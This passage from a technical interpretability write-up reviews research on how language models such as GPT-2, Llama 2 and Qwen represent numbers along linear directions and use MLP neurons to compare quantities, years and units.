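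Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran both kinds of test on a comparison circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLPs. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The score was the probability of possible end years minus that of impossible ones, and the full model scored 81.7%. The circuit was largely sufficient, because the score was still 72.7% when only the circuit received the real start year. It was also necessary, because the score fell to −36.6% when everything except the circuit received the real start year.

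In GPT-2, removing the curve, meaning the principal components that showed the years in order, hardly changed the score. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could read from the attention heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%. GPT-2 may have had another copy of the year, or its MLPs, which can read information nonlinearly, may have recovered the year from what remained. These results suggest that GPT-2 doesn't depend on the removed directions alone, but they are compatible with a direction being sufficient in Qwen.

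Hanna and colleagues also found that the computation is split across neurons, as it is in Qwen. Each important neuron raises or lowers the probability of certain years, and no neuron can compute "greater than" alone. Adding the outputs of the ten most important neurons in one MLP gives a rough version of "greater than".

### Other evidence for a number direction

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) calls this kind of code monotonic. A representation is monotonic if the hidden states differ only along one direction and keep the order of the values, even if the spacing is uneven.

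They asked Llama 2 13B when the philosopher Karl Popper was born and moved the hidden states along single directions. Moving them along one direction changed the answer from 1902 to as late as 2012 or as early as 1880. That direction was the fifth component of their regression, but its effect was more orderly than that of the first. For birth years in general, the rank correlation between edit size and the answer was 0.84. It was 0.55 for longitude, which wraps around at 180°. But it was also low for population (0.65), which doesn't wrap around, so wrapping may not explain the low correlation for longitude.

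The directions weren't specific to one property, because editing along the birth-year direction also changed the model's answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. Predicting most properties nearly as well as possible took two to six dimensions, and Heinzerling and Inui think their one-dimensional edits were probably too simple.

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, applied such edits to questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". They used the same kind of regression to find a birth-year direction, then shifted the second name's hidden state along that direction. This changed the models' answers more often than shifting it along a random direction did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect vanished at about layer 16. This fits the later account, in which the model has already stored the result of the comparison by layer 15,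 so shifting the number after that is too late to change the answer.

However, El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the predicted direction. Qwen also did poorly at the task, answering at most 58% of the questions correctly under any of ten prompts.

A model can have a clear linear direction for number size and still compare numbers badly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Linear classifiers on the models' hidden states identified the larger number at least 93% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. The models made no errors when both numbers used the same notation. Probes trained on plain decimals worked much less well on scientific notation, and vice versa, so the direction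 for size also depended on notation.

Yuchi and colleagues also found that when two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the sizes estimated by linear probes was no better than guessing. In four of the seven models, a classifier trained directly on the comparison was still much more accurate on these pairs, which suggests that these models compute the comparison from something more precise than the probed direction. They did not edit the hidden states, so they make no claim about how the models use them.

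### How linear is this account?

The representation in Qwen is linear in the sense that each number is represented along a single direction. Uneven spacing along that direction doesn't matter for comparison, because for any increasing function f, f(y₁) > f(y₂) exactly when y₁ > y₂. If both numbers use the same f, up to scale, the boundary between the two answers is a straight line in the plane of the two directions. If one direction were logarithmic and the other evenly spaced, the boundary would be curved. Hindupur and colleagues found that a straight boundary separates the two answers well.

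The computation is not linear, because the neurons divide the plane into regions before combining the results. They may do this partly because the numbers are spaced logarithmically. On a natural-log scale, the gap between 10 and 20 is 0.69, but the gap between 80 and 90 is only 0.12, so a single neuron responding to the difference would get a much weaker signal for large numbers. Neurons that handle separate ranges could amplify the signal by different amounts.

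When neurons each respond to a limited range of numbers, different neurons become active in turn as the number rises. Their joint activity then traces a curve, even if the number moves along a straight line in the residual stream. The claim that Qwen uses a line for comparison therefore applies to the MLP's input, but not to what the MLP does with it.

Comparisons between measurements in different units show the limits of a simple line more clearly. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. On a logarithmic scale, converting units only requires adding a constant, so a model with one direction for numerals and one for units could find the right answer with a weighted sum. In base 10, 110 exceeds 1.2 by 1.96, but a metre exceeds a centimetre by 2, so 1.2 m is larger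 by 0.04.

But the models often failed on such close pairs. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the exact logarithmic differences explained only 6% of the variance in the model's preferences on these pairs, while two coarse cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. The model's behaviour is therefore closer to weighing these cues against each other than to adding the exact differences. Sasaki and colleagues also changed the models' answers by patching subspaces for the two differences, but each subspace had 512 dimensions, so this is not evidence for a single direction.

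### Why other tasks need more than a direction

Comparing two values requires only their order, which a line preserves. Arithmetic that wraps around doesn't follow a single order, because January comes after December. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B handles months by adding first and then converting the sum to a month. Its additions still use circles for the digits, however.

Detecting two values a fixed distance apart requires a response that rises and then falls as the distance between them grows. Whether this requires a curve depends on which part of the model compares the values. An attention score can peak at a chosen offset only if the hidden states lie on a curve, as with the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. MLP neurons can produce a peak from a straight line, because one neuron can switch on at the start of a range and another can cancel it at the end. In Qwen, attention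 only brings the two numbers together and the MLPs compare them, so the hidden states don't need to be curved for this task.
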